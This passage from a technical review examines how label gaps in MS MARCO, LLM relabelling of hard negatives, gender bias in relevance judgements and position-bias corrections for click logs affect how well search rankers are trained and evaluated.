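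Word frequency can't explain the failures on "watermelon" and "not", which are both common. The training data seems to contain few examples in which a detail or a negation decides which document is relevant. Random negatives rarely provide such examples, since a model can rule out a passage about tax law for a query about dog-free hotels without understanding "free". More training queries of the usual kind would therefore do little for negation, even if they included many rare names. Promptriever's specially written hard negatives and the keyword training for CapRetrieval suggest that examples aimed at the missing distinction can help, although the keyword training also made other searches worse.

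## What audits of training collections show

Researchers audit a training collection by checking its examples directly, whereas most studies of rare names, details and negation infer gaps in the training data from a system's mistakes. Some auditors then correct the examples, retrain the same model and measure the difference. Much of this work concerns MS MARCO because so many learned search systems are trained on it.

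### How annotators labelled MS MARCO

*MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team at Microsoft built the collection, originally to test reading comprehension. The team used a classifier to remove queries that weren't questions from Bing's logs, then sampled about a million of the rest. For each question, Bing retrieved web pages and software extracted about ten passages from them. Human editors read the passages, wrote an answer and marked the passages they had used. They didn't have to mark every passage that contained the answer, because one good passage was enough to write it.

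The search version of MS MARCO combines the passages from all the questions into one collection of 8.8 million and treats the marked passages as relevant. Developers who train on it usually treat all the others as irrelevant, although the editor saw only about ten passages for each question.

Bing therefore influenced the examples in several ways. If none of the ten passages contained an answer, the question has no positive example and can't be used for training, so many questions on which Bing did badly are missing. Editors also saw the passages in Bing's order, and an editor who stopped at the first good answer would have marked the one Bing ranked highest. *The tale of two MS MARCO* (2023) points out that every passage is in the collection because Bing returned it for one of the queries. MS MARCO therefore can't be used to test whether a newer system would find pages that Bing never returned.

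Restricting the collection to questions also probably excludes single-word queries like "watermelon", though short forms like "barack obama age" can pass as questions. About 53% of the questions ask for a description and only 6% for a person. These patterns are consistent with the weakness of dense retrievers on short queries for a single thing, but they don't prove what causes it.

### How many relevant passages editors left unmarked

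In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) examined the 6,980 MS MARCO queries that developers use to check their systems. Of these, 94% have exactly one passage marked as relevant. The researchers ran a keyword search followed by two rerankers, and for 5,112 queries the top result was not the marked passage. Crowd workers compared the two passages without knowing which was which, and judged the top result the better answer 58.6% of the time.

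For the query "what are the steps to a waltz dance", for example, the marked passage refers to a missing diagram and gives only the leader's steps. The reranker's choice explains the basic box step in words.

Often both passages were good answers, even though one was preferred. That is enough to cause trouble in training, which treats the unmarked passage as wrong. *RocketQA* (2020) gives a more direct estimate. It reports a manual check of top-ranked MS MARCO passages without a mark, in which about 70% were judged relevant or highly relevant. That figure applies only to the top of the ranking, which is also where developers look for hard negatives.

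Missing marks also affect tests. For 500 queries, Arabzadeh and colleagues collected the top passage from each of 12 strong systems, added the marked passage and had crowd workers compare them in pairs. They then rescored the systems using the winning passages as the right answers. A hypothetical system that always put the original marked passage first would have scored 0.33, while the 12 systems scored between 0.47 and 0.58. The order of the leading systems also changed. This comparison favours the 12 systems, because nearly all the candidates came from their results, but it suggests that small differences on the MS MARCO leaderboard mean little.

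Larger differences between systems are more trustworthy. The organisers of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, had assessors judge many more passages for a small set of queries. Rerankers built on language models still did well in this evaluation, although the top system on the MS MARCO leaderboard ranked lower.

### What a false negative does to the model

The contrastive loss pushes the score of negative $j$ down with a force equal to its share of the softmax, $p_j$. In a dense retriever the score is a dot product, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the negative's vector is $p_j\,E_Q(q)$. Training moves against the derivative, which for a step of size $\eta$ pushes the vector in this direction:

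$$E_D(d^-_j)\;\to\;E_D(d^-_j)-\eta\,p_j\,E_Q(q)$$

The passage moves directly away from the query, and it moves further the better it matches. (In practice training adjusts the encoder's parameters, so passages with similar text move too.)

Suppose the marked passage scores 2, an unmarked passage with a better answer scores 3, and an irrelevant passage scores 0. Their shares are 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04, so the better answer receives about 95% of the downward push. Without that passage, the marked one would have a share of 0.88 and the total push would be 0.12 instead of 0.74, so one wrong label makes this example about six times as influential as it should be.

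If editors had missed relevant passages at random, many of the effects on the model would cancel out. Suppose every query has two relevant passages, one that repeats the query's words and one that paraphrases them. If editors are equally likely to mark either one, each kind of passage is the positive half the time, and the model learns no general preference between them. But if the old search system shows editors only the passages that repeat the words, the paraphrase is always the negative. Because of these unequal labelling rates, the model learns to rank paraphrases lower for other queries too.

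Cai, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Hard Negatives or False Negatives*, call this pooling bias, after the "pool" of documents that existing systems select for annotators. The exact preferences MS MARCO inherited are hard to identify because Bajaj and colleagues describe Bing's passage system only as state of the art.

### Do better hard negatives make training worse?

A stronger retriever ranks more of the unmarked relevant passages near the top, so hard negatives picked from its results should include more false negatives. Cai and colleagues tested this by training a BERT reranker on negatives from BM25 and, separately, on negatives from ANCE, a dense retriever with much better recall on MS MARCO. The reranker's MRR@10 was 0.356 with BM25 negatives and 0.340 with ANCE negatives.

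But the two rerankers also reordered different short lists, one from BM25 and one from ANCE. Comparing both on ANCE's short list would be fairer, and the paper includes the scores needed to do so.

| Source of training negatives (all rerank ANCE's results) | MS MARCO passages, MRR@10 | MS MARCO documents, MRR@10 | TREC passages, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.349 | 0.390 | 0.691 |
| ANCE | 0.340 | 0.409 | 0.697 |
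| ANCE, with the correction below | 0.364 | 0.423 | 0.724 |

Training with ANCE's negatives gave slightly worse results on MS MARCO passages, but better results on whole documents and slightly better results on the 43 TREC queries, which have much fuller labels. So the evidence that harder negatives are harmful is weaker than the paper's headline result suggests. Their difficulty seems to help enough to make up for many of the false negatives among them.

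The correction compensates for unequal labelling rates by estimating them. One model estimates relevance, and a second estimates the chance that the old system showed a passage to the annotator. Each training pair then gets the weight

$$w=\frac{P(\text{shown}\mid d^-)}{P(\text{shown}\mid d^+)}$$

A negative gets a large weight if the old system would have shown it, because an annotator probably saw it and didn't mark it. Otherwise it gets a small weight, because probably nobody judged it.

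The method improved the results in every column, so some of the harm can be repaired. It is less clear whether it works for the stated reason. The data don't record which passages annotators saw, and the two models have the same design and mirror-image losses, so nothing guarantees that one of them learns the old system's preferences.

### Relabelling the negatives

In *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models to correct the relevance labels in seven training datasets. The datasets contained about 680,000 examples, including 486,000 from MS MARCO. Each example had a query, one or more passages marked relevant and a list of hard negatives.

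GPT-4o-mini first looked for relevant passages among the hard negatives. When it found any, the more expensive GPT-4o judged the example again. The two stages cost roughly $300 and $3,000. The audit left out ArguAna, a set of arguments and counter-arguments, because a relevant passage there is one that disagrees with the query. The table shows how many examples had at least one false negative according to GPT-4o.

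| | Examples | Hard negatives per query | Examples with a false negative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 25 | 326,301 | 67% |
| FiQA (finance) | 5,500 | 15 | 1,833 | 33% |
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 98.5 | 19,199 | 33% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 29,096 | 20 | 3,577 | 12% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 84,516 | 20 | 4,756 | 6% |
| SciDocsRR (scientific papers) | 12,655 | 20 | 351 | 3% |

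The paper's text gives the MS MARCO share as 56% in both the first and published versions, but the counts work out to 67%. GPT-4o probably found 67%, because the counts also match the paper's statement that MS MARCO contains 91.6% of all the affected examples. The shares aren't directly comparable between datasets, since a longer list of negatives is more likely to include a false one.

#### How reliable was the judge?

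Three people judged 670 pairs of queries and hard negatives without seeing the models' decisions. Thakur and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.39 for GPT-4o. If people and GPT-4o each judged the passage relevant in half the pairs, a kappa of 0.39 would mean they agreed on about 70% of the pairs.

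GPT-4o and the original labels still often disagree. For a query asking whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, GPT-4o wrongly accepted a passage about a third magazine, *Food & Wine*. In another example, the original label was wrong. The query asks when the world's premier ice hockey league began, and a passage labeled relevant gives 1997, the year one of its teams was founded. GPT-4o accepted a passage with the correct year, 1917.

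The 67% could easily be too high. In 58% of the affected examples, GPT-4o called only one passage a false negative, so a single wrong decision would be enough to count the example as affected. The figure could also be too low, because all 670 pairs came from examples with a suspected false negative, so the check could not detect those the models missed in other examples.

#### What happened after retraining

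Thakur and colleagues compared three treatments: dropping every affected example, dropping only the false negatives, and relabelling the false negatives as positives. When relabelling, they also discarded queries with more than seven false negatives, such as "what color is amber urine?", as probably too vague. They trained E5, a small dense retriever, and a larger one based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows average nDCG@10 on 16 BEIR datasets and on the seven whose sources were not in the training data.

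| | E5, seven unseen | E5, all 16 | Qwen2.5-7B, seven unseen | Qwen2.5-7B, all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.425 | 0.508 | 0.441 | 0.504 |
| Drop affected examples | 0.423 | 0.506 | not tested | not tested |
| Drop false negatives | 0.431 | 0.511 | 0.433 | 0.502 |
| Relabel as positives | 0.445 | 0.515 | 0.454 | 0.518 |

Relabelling worked best for both models. The queries, passages and training method stayed nearly the same, so this result is much better evidence that labels affect performance on unfamiliar subjects than a comparison of two unrelated models would be. The text gives a gain of 3.2 points out of 100 for E5 on the unseen datasets, but the table supports only 2.0.

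Most of the benefit of relabelling seems to come from the additional positives, which show the model several ways of answering the same query. Dropping the false negatives instead produced less than a third of the gain for E5 and made the Qwen model slightly worse, which suggests that the main problem is not that false negatives push relevant passages away. Dropping every affected example removed about half of the training data and hardly changed the result, so those examples contributed little before relabelling.

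The gains were uneven. On Robust04, a set of difficult searches of news articles, E5 rose from 0.442 to 0.497, which accounts for about 40% of its gain on the unseen datasets. On Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, E5 fell from 0.391 to 0.367 and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.370 to 0.360, for reasons that are unclear. A developer of a climate fact-checking tool who looked only at the average would have chosen the model that did worse on climate claims.

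Relabelling also leaves much of the pooling bias in place. The first version of *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints the full instructions to the judge, which uses the marked passage as a guide and looks for others that contain all its necessary parts. A passage that answers the query in a different way may therefore fail. The judge also sees only the hard negatives on the list, so a relevant passage that both Bing and the later retriever missed remains unlabelled. Relabelling also doesn't add queries in missing languages or on missing subjects.

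### A second relabelling study

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, repeated the experiment on the same seven datasets with an open model, Qwen3-32B. The model copied an answer from each passage, or reported that there was none, and then ranked the answers. They relabeled passages as positives if their answers ranked above the marked passage's answer. They removed passages with lower-ranked answers from training, since these may be partly relevant, and kept passages without an answer as negatives.

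With this treatment, E5's average rose from 0.508 to 0.521 on all 16 datasets and from 0.425 to 0.446 on the seven unseen datasets, almost the same as the 0.445 that GPT-4o's labels produced. Its score on Climate-FEVER stayed at 0.391, so relabelling doesn't necessarily cause the drop seen earlier. A larger retriever based on the language model Mistral-7B improved from 0.546 to 0.554 overall.

The size of the labelling model made a big difference. When Qwen3-8B did the labelling instead of Qwen3-32B, E5's score dropped to 0.501, below its score with the original labels. Qwen3-8B changed an average of 3.1 of each query's ten negatives to positives, compared with 1.6 for Qwen3-32B. Yet the two models had similar agreement with people on 500 pairs, with a kappa of 0.31 for Qwen3-8B and 0.37 for Qwen3-32B. A developer can't assume that a modest kappa is good enough, and should retrain and test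 before adopting the new labels.

The paper's results don't show which of its two steps helps E5. What looks like a copying error affects its scores for relabelling alone, which are identical on all 16 datasets to those Thakur and colleagues published for a different treatment, which dropped the false negatives that GPT-4o-mini found. For the Mistral model, relabelling alone gained 0.005 and dropping doubtful negatives alone gained 0.001, which again suggests that extra positives matter most.

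### Dropping whole datasets

Before relabelling any examples, Thakur and colleagues removed eight of the 15 datasets in a popular training collection, cutting it from 1.6 million examples to 680,000. Training E5 on the smaller collection raised its average score on 14 BEIR datasets from 0.519 to 0.529. Removing only ELI5, a set of questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, raised the average to 0.525.

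More data can therefore be worse than less, but this evidence is weaker than the relabelling result because the researchers used BEIR scores to choose which datasets to keep. They kept ArguAna, for instance, because leaving it out reduced the score on ArguAna's own test from 0.652 to 0.434. Six of the seven datasets they kept have a matching test among the 14, and none of the eight they dropped does. Someone with different searches might need to keep different data.

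Most of the gain, however, came from tests other than those matching ones. TREC-COVID rose from 0.731 to 0.781 and Touché-2020 from 0.181 to 0.242, together accounting for about four-fifths of the total improvement. Five of the 14 scores fell, with the largest drops in scientific papers (0.233 to 0.204) and finance (0.444 to 0.421). Removing data, like adding it, evidently improves results for some groups of queries and worsens them for others.

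### When models make the examples and the test

Language models can also write the training examples. Model-written queries greatly improved the retrievers tested on FormBench, but model-written hard negatives, passages that resemble the right answer but are wrong, have been less successful. *Don't Retrieve, Generate* used four language models to write hard negatives and trained a small retriever on them. On ten BEIR datasets, the retriever did consistently worse than when it was trained on real passages selected from the collection by BM25 or a reranker. Using a larger model to write the negatives didn't always help, and a model with 14 billion parameters gave better results than one with 30 billion. Real collections may contain kinds of near-miss that models don't generate.

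Labels from a language model also depend on what the model learned in training. Choi and colleagues instruct the ranking model to work out the most likely answer from its own knowledge and to rank answers that contradict it lower. This helps when the model's answer is correct and the passage is wrong. But if a country has changed its capital since the model's training ended, the model could rank an outdated passage above a current one. Retrievers already tend to favour answers that are likely under their language models, and labels made this way could strengthen that tendency.

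The same instructions preserve mistakes in the original labels, because they require any answer that disagrees with the marked passage to rank below it. In the ice hockey example, the passage giving 1917 would drop out of training, and the one giving 1997 would remain a positive example.

Evaluation can also mislead when similar models judge the finished system. Suppose system A returns 60 relevant passages in 100 and 40 that only discuss the right topic, while system B returns 65 relevant passages and 35 that are obviously unrelated. People would prefer B, but a model that accepts every relevant passage and a quarter of those that are only on topic would score A at 70 and B at 65. If A had been trained on that model's labels, it would have learned to make the same errors that the model misses as a judge.

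Thakur and colleagues also tested the effect of relabelling on AIR-Bench, a set of tests that language models generated without human involvement, and E5's score rose from 0.368 to 0.386. That gain could partly reflect preferences shared between the models that relabelled the data and those that generated the tests. But the gain on BEIR's unseen datasets, which people constructed, was just as large, so shared preferences can't explain all of the improvement.

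The choice of test affects comparisons between methods. In another treatment, E5 learned to imitate a reranker's scores instead of using corrected labels. It scored 0.401 on AIR-Bench, a machine-made test, well above the 0.386 from relabelling, but on BEIR the two were practically equal (0.514 and 0.515).

### Gender stereotypes in labels and rankings

Training labels can also cause a system to learn social patterns that have nothing to do with relevance. If passages about surgeons that are labeled relevant contain "he" more often than the negative examples do, training pushes the model to rank passages with "he" higher in searches about surgeons.

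Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, took MS MARCO queries that don't mention gender and compared the male and female words in the top results. All the systems, including BM25, favoured male words, but the learned rerankers did so more strongly, especially those built on models like BERT. Since every system searched the same collection, an imbalance in the collection can't explain that increase.

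The rerankers' bias generally increased when they started from word vectors learned on general text. Some of it probably came from that text, so the labels were not necessarily the cause.

Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues later examined the labels directly in *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets* (2021). They found stereotyped differences between the passages that annotators had marked as relevant to queries about men and those marked as relevant to queries about women. In *De-biasing Relevance Judgements for Fair Ranking* (2023), Bigdeli and colleagues tested whether such bias affects rerankers trained on the labels. They paired comparable queries about different genders whose marked passages had similar levels of gender bias, and trained rerankers on these balanced examples without changing the loss. These rerankers showed less gender bias than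 those trained on the original examples and ranked relevant passages about as well.

This is fairly good evidence that skewed labels contribute to the bias, because the researchers changed the training examples but not the training method. It also suggests that reducing this bias needn't reduce accuracy, at least as measured by MS MARCO's labels. But measures based on gendered words are crude. They count a biography of a male surgeon as biased towards men even if it is the best answer to the query, and they miss a passage that describes nursing as women's work without using any of the listed words.

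## What search logs show about learning from clicks

The editors who labelled MS MARCO could mark only the passages that Bing had retrieved for them. Click logs have a similar gap, because people can't click on what the engine doesn't display. The logs are still attractive as training data because they contain the queries people type, including the rare ones. Researchers in a field called unbiased learning to rank have therefore developed ways to correct for what users didn't see. These corrections work in simulations but have made little difference on the largest public log from a real search engine.

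### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

The simplest theory of clicking, the position-based model, assumes that a user clicks on a document if they look at its position and find it relevant:

$$P(\text{click}\mid d,k)=\theta_k\,\gamma_d$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the probability that the user looks at position $k$, and $\gamma_d$ is the probability that a user who sees document $d$ finds it relevant to the query. Suppose an engine always puts document A first and document B fourth for some query. Everyone looks at the first result, and a quarter of users look at the fourth.

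| | Position | Chance of being seen | Relevance | Clicks in 1,000 searches | Clicks divided by chance of being seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 400 | 400 |
| B | 4 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 150 | 600 |

A model trained on the raw clicks would keep A first, although B is more relevant. The remedy is the same as for labels missing at known rates. Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the probability that the user saw the result, which researchers call the propensity. If $c$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, its average is $\theta_k\gamma_d$, so the weighted average is the relevance:

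$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c}{\theta_k}\right]=\frac{\theta_k\,\gamma_d}{\theta_k}=\gamma_d$$

In training, a click on B then counts four times as much as a click on A. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) gives the general result that, under suitable assumptions, the weighted training loss matches the loss that unbiased exposure would have produced.

The weights also magnify noise. In this example, the method puts B first only about 59% of the time after ten searches, and it needs about 230 searches to reach 98%.

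The result also depends on correct assumptions about why users click. Some users click on an irrelevant top result because they trust the search engine, which researchers call trust bias. If half the users who see an irrelevant document in first place click on it anyway, A's click rate is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70. Dividing by 1 leaves that rate unchanged, so A wrongly stays ahead of B. A correction for trust bias has to subtract these extra clicks before dividing, which requires estimating how many there are.

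Users also differ. Niu, Yan and Wen (2025) object in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* that most corrections assume an "average" user. Suppose everyone searching for B's subject is a specialist, and half of these specialists look at position four, compared with a quarter of users overall. Dividing by 0.25 then gives B a relevance of 1.20, which is twice the true figure and impossible for a probability.

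The same clicks mean something different under the cascade model, which assumes that users read from the top, click on the first relevant result and stop. If someone clicks only on the third result, this model implies that they rejected the first two and never saw the fourth. Under the position-based model, they may or may not have seen the first, second or fourth. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) present *CLAX*, a software library that fits ten click models, and report that the more detailed ones can produce better rankings than a widely used model based on position.

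### The loop between ranker and log

Suppose that document C would satisfy 90% of the people who made this search, but the engine ranks it 50th and nobody looks that far down. C has no clicks and no chance of being seen, so there is nothing to reweight. This violates the overlap condition, and no estimate of position bias can correct for this.

The engine's developers then train a new ranker on the log. Because C wasn't among the displayed results, the new ranker scores it by its resemblance to documents that people clicked on. C may move up to the first page if it is worded like those documents, but if it answers the query in unfamiliar terms, it will probably stay near 50th place and get no clicks in the next log either. PubMed, the database of medical research, also trains its ranking on clicks, so a relevant trial could stay low in its results for the same reason.

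A loop can also form among documents that the engine displays. Without weighting, A's 400 clicks keep it in first place, where it collects another 400 from the next thousand searches, so the evidence for the wrong order keeps growing. Correct weighting breaks this loop, but it doesn't help C.

An engine could break the rest of the loop by occasionally showing C near the top. This is practical for popular queries, though it gives some users worse results. But if a query gets only 20 searches a year, showing C in fourth place for a tenth of them means showing it there twice. Even though C is highly relevant, the chance of getting at least one click is only about 40%.

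Most queries in a real log are closer to the second case. Baidu, a Chinese search engine, released a log of 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) uses a random sample of this log with about 1.8 million training sessions. The sample contains 1.38 million different queries, or about 1.3 sessions per query. Users saw each query-document pair 1.24 times on average and clicked roughly once for every ten pairs. Popular queries repeat more often in the full log, but a query typed only once still has just one session.

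A learned ranker can partly make up for this by pooling clicks from similar queries, but pooling helps much less when the log has no closely similar queries.

Researchers often make the gap larger by discarding sessions without clicks. For example, *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) uses a subset of the Baidu log that excludes them. In the sample that Hager and colleagues studied, 53% of sessions had no clicks. Some users in these sessions presumably found the answer on the results page, but others found nothing useful, and the engine most needs to improve on their queries.

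### One click rate, several explanations

So far the chance of being seen has been a known number. In practice developers have to estimate it from the same clicks, and this may be impossible. If B always appears in fourth place, its click rate of 0.15 fits any of these explanations:

| Chance of seeing position 4 | Relevance of B | Click rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
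| 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

B should rank above A, whose relevance is 0.40, only if the first row is right. In statistical terms, the parameters are not identifiable, because a billion more searches with the same ranking would give the same click rate and leave all three rows possible.

In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) analysed this problem for two-tower models, which many companies use. One neural network, or tower, scores the relevance of a document to a query, and the other scores the effect of its position. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum to a click probability:

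$$P(\text{click}\mid q,d,k)=\sigma(\theta_k+\gamma_{q,d}),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

(Here $\theta$ and $\gamma$ are scores, which can be negative, instead of probabilities.) After training, the engine uses only the relevance tower. But suppose we add any number $\Delta_k$ to the score of position $k$ and subtract it from the relevance of every document displayed there:

$$\theta'_k=\theta_k+\Delta_k,\qquad \gamma'_{q,d}=\gamma_{q,d}-\Delta_k$$

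Each sum stays the same, so every predicted click does too. If each document always appears in the same position, we can choose a different $\Delta_k$ for each position and reorder the documents however we like, and the model will still fit the log equally well.

#### Two ways to separate them

Moving documents between positions solves the problem. If the engine sometimes puts B first and its click rate there is 0.60, only the first row of the table fits the data. In the two-tower model, a document that appears in both positions 1 and 2 has one relevance score, so $\Delta_1$ must equal $\Delta_2$.

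Not every document has to move. If some documents appear in both positions 1 and 2, and others in both 2 and 3, the shifts at all three positions must be equal. An equal shift everywhere doesn't affect the ranking. But if no document links positions 1 to 3 with positions 4 and 5, all the documents in the lower group could be scored too high or too low together. An engine can create these links by randomising part of the display. Developers can also look for documents that happened to move, for example because two rankers ran at once in a trial.

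Similar documents can take the place of identical ones. Suppose the relevance tower computes its score from a list of features $x$, and the score changes by at most $L$ for each unit of difference in the features. If a document at position $k$ has features $x_1$ and one at position $k'$ has features $x_2$, then

$$|\Delta_k-\Delta_{k'}|\le 2L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

With $L=2$ and a distance of 0.05, the two shifts can differ by at most 0.2, enough to raise a click probability from 50% to 55%. The closer the documents are, the smaller the possible error. However, adding features makes close matches rarer, and a deep network can give very different scores to similar documents, which makes $L$ large.

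Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke tested both remedies by simulating a million search sessions with queries and documents from a Bing dataset. A model with a separate relevance score for every query-document pair recovered the true effect of position only when documents changed position in the ranking. Models that used features recovered it even when the ranking never changed.

A position effect estimated from popular queries can therefore be used to correct clicks on rare ones, provided people scan the results in the same way for both. They may not, because someone whose first three results are poor will probably read further down. If half of such users look at position four but the correction is based on a quarter, their clicks there count twice as much as they should.

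### Errors that follow the production ranker

Even with enough swaps or similar documents, a model can get the position effect wrong if it lacks information used by the production ranker, the one in use when the engine recorded the clicks. Suppose two documents have identical features in the new model, but their true relevance is 0.6 and 0.3. The production ranker uses an extra signal, such as site reliability records, and puts the more relevant document first. Everyone looks at position one and 80% look at position two, so the click rates are 0.60 and 0.24.

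The new model has to give both documents the same relevance. It then fits the clicks best by setting the chance of seeing position two at 0.24/0.60 = 0.4, half the true figure. On other queries, this setting doubles the estimated relevance of whatever was in second place. The error is larger the better the ranker was at putting good documents first.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke proved that the production ranker has no such influence if the model can reproduce users' behaviour exactly and its parameters are identifiable. If the model makes systematic errors that are related to where the ranker placed documents, the ranking can amplify the bias. They simulated three cases: a model too simple for the users' behaviour, a model with only 100 of the ranker's 136 features, and a ranker that sorted documents by expert labels. The estimated position effect was wrong in all three, and the error was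 larger when the display varied less.

As a partial remedy, they weighted each observation by the inverse of how often the ranker put that document in that position. This removed most of the ranker's influence, but not the error from the model's own flaws. The weighting did nothing when the ranking was fixed, because each document then always appeared in the same position.

These results come from idealised simulations in which users behaved exactly as the position part of the model assumed. They also weaken some earlier simulation evidence that better production rankers lead to worse two-tower models. In several of those earlier simulations, the good ranker sorted on the expert labels. When Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke replaced it with a ranker trained on the available features, the effect became much smaller.

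### What happened on Baidu's log

Researchers can test the corrections on real clicks using Baidu's log, which comes with 7,008 queries for which experts graded the relevance of documents from 0 to 4. The dataset's creators reported in 2022 that four standard corrections did no better overall than training on raw clicks.

Hager and colleagues found several problems with that experiment. A random order of the judged documents scored higher than every model tested. The creators had used position effects supplied with a software library instead of measuring them on Baidu's users. More than 20% of the displayed documents were placeholders, such as a box of related searches. Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders, measured the position effects, trained new language models and tuned each small reranker separately.

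The table shows DCG@10, which is nDCG@10 without normalization, so scores can exceed 1. "Separately" means that the model learned to predict each click on its own, and "together" means that it learned by comparing all the results on a page. The last column shows a two-tower model where training was separate, and elsewhere dual learning, which alternates between estimating relevance and estimating position effects.

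| | Raw clicks | Inverse propensity weighting | Two-tower or dual learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reranker, language-model features, separately | 7.55 | 7.44 | 7.64 |
| Small reranker, language-model features, together | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.89 |
| Small reranker, keyword features, separately | 6.76 | 6.72 | 6.70 |
| Small reranker, keyword features, together | 7.44 | 7.52 | 7.51 |
| Full language model, separately | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
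| Full language model, together | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

For the small rerankers in the table, the corrections changed the score by about 0.1 at most, while comparing results with one another added 0.3 to 0.7. The corrections had larger effects with full language models, but most were harmful. The best model in the table learned from raw clicks.

BM25 with its standard settings scored 9.54, higher than all of them. Random order scored 6.69, so the best click-trained model achieved only about 63% of BM25's improvement over chance. The keyword features included the BM25 score, so the small rerankers could have matched BM25 by ranking by that score alone, but they learned a worse rule from the clicks.

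Yet the corrections improved click prediction, as intended. With keyword features, the two-tower model reduced the loss on new clicks from 0.247 to 0.228, but it did not rank documents better by the experts' standards.

*RewardRank* (2025), a newer method that learns to predict whether a whole page of results will get a click, scored 8.42 under the same protocol. That beats the other small rerankers but is still well below BM25.

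### Why did the corrections fail?

Hager and colleagues estimated position bias among Baidu's users in four ways and found a strong effect each time, which counts against the obvious explanation that these users have no position bias. They also take this agreement as evidence against an identifiability problem. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because three of the methods rely on the same documents appearing in different positions, and they acknowledge that documents probably moved for reasons the log doesn't record. If Baidu moved a document up for the users most likely to want it, all three methods would exaggerate the effect of position.

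#### Different documents and different queries

Distribution shift is a more convincing explanation. The models learned from the top ten results, while the experts also judged documents sampled from the top 1,000 candidates. Nearly every result on the first page probably contains the query words, so BM25 scores barely help predict which one gets the click, and the models learn to give them little weight. Among a thousand candidates, many of them irrelevant, the same scores are very useful. This would explain how a model with BM25 as an input could do worse than BM25 alone.

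*Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) provides some direct support for this. Yu, Bi and colleagues expanded the training data of click-trained rankers with documents that people had confirmed were irrelevant. The rankers then got better at separating relevant documents from irrelevant ones and at grading the relevant ones. The experiment used only ten such documents, so it is preliminary.

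The judged queries also differed from the training queries. Only 12.7% of them appeared in the 1.8 million sessions used to train the small rerankers, though the full log would presumably contain more. The full language models were trained on a much larger part of the log and still performed worse than BM25, so a small sample can't be the only reason for the poor results.

#### A strong production ranker

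Baidu's own ranker may have been so good that there was little left to learn from its clicks. This fits Hager and colleagues' observation that models with high scores tended to agree with Baidu's original order. In *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank*, Mao, Zou and colleagues (2024) suggest that Baidu may already correct for position, so correcting again brings no benefit. This seems doubtful, because users still prefer the top of the page when the ranker is corrected, and the new clicks still showed a strong position bias.

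Mao and colleagues also suggest that correcting for position alone is too narrow, since users may click on a result because it has a video or takes up more of the screen. But Hager and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, correcting for position still helped when users' behaviour was more complicated than the model assumed.

#### Users and experts may disagree

The experts judged documents outside the context of a search, whereas a user may be on the third query of a session and want something the expert couldn't guess. A model that predicts clicks well could therefore serve users better than BM25 despite a lower score from the experts' judgments. This could explain better click predictions without better expert scores, but so could distribution shift. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need clicks on the queries and documents that the experts judged.

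Disagreement is probably not the full explanation, because Yu and colleagues also used expert grades and found that clicks were good training data for popular queries.

### Popular and rare queries

Yu and colleagues compared rerankers of the same kind trained on clicks and on labels from a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, which graded the same top-ten results. They used one log from the Chinese search engine Sogou and a private one from Baidu, each with about 260,000 training queries. For both clicks and model labels, the table shows nDCG@10 for the method that did best on Sogou, which they then also used on Baidu.

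| | Frequent queries | Middle | Rare queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sogou, clicks | 0.947 | 0.859 | 0.847 |
| Sogou, model-written labels | 0.945 | 0.889 | 0.853 |
| Baidu, clicks | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.571 |
| Baidu, model-written labels | 0.620 | 0.654 | 0.621 |

The Baidu figures are the clearest evidence that learning from clicks is worse for rare queries. The reranker trained on clicks scored 0.056 lower on rare queries than on frequent ones. When trained on model-written labels, it did equally well on both, so rare queries don't seem to be harder in themselves.

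Sogou's log gives weaker support. On rare queries, model-written labels beat clicks by only 0.006, and clicks did better when only the top result was scored (0.640 against 0.610). On frequent queries, clicks were far better at choosing the top result (0.923 against 0.833). Popular queries usually have many relevant results, and clicks help to show which ones people trust or prefer. A language model can't easily judge this from the text.

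Yu and colleagues also gave the rerankers extra features. Measures of keyword matching helped the click-trained ones most, especially on rare queries. This fits the result on Baidu's public log, where BM25 had an advantage over models trained on clicks.

Correcting for position again made almost no difference. On the Sogou log, raw clicks scored 0.867 overall and dual learning scored 0.866. Yu and colleagues report consistent gains from three newer methods that try to separate relevance from position, but over the top ten results only one of them beat raw clicks, by 0.001. The gains were larger for the top result alone, where the best method scored 0.725 compared with 0.699.

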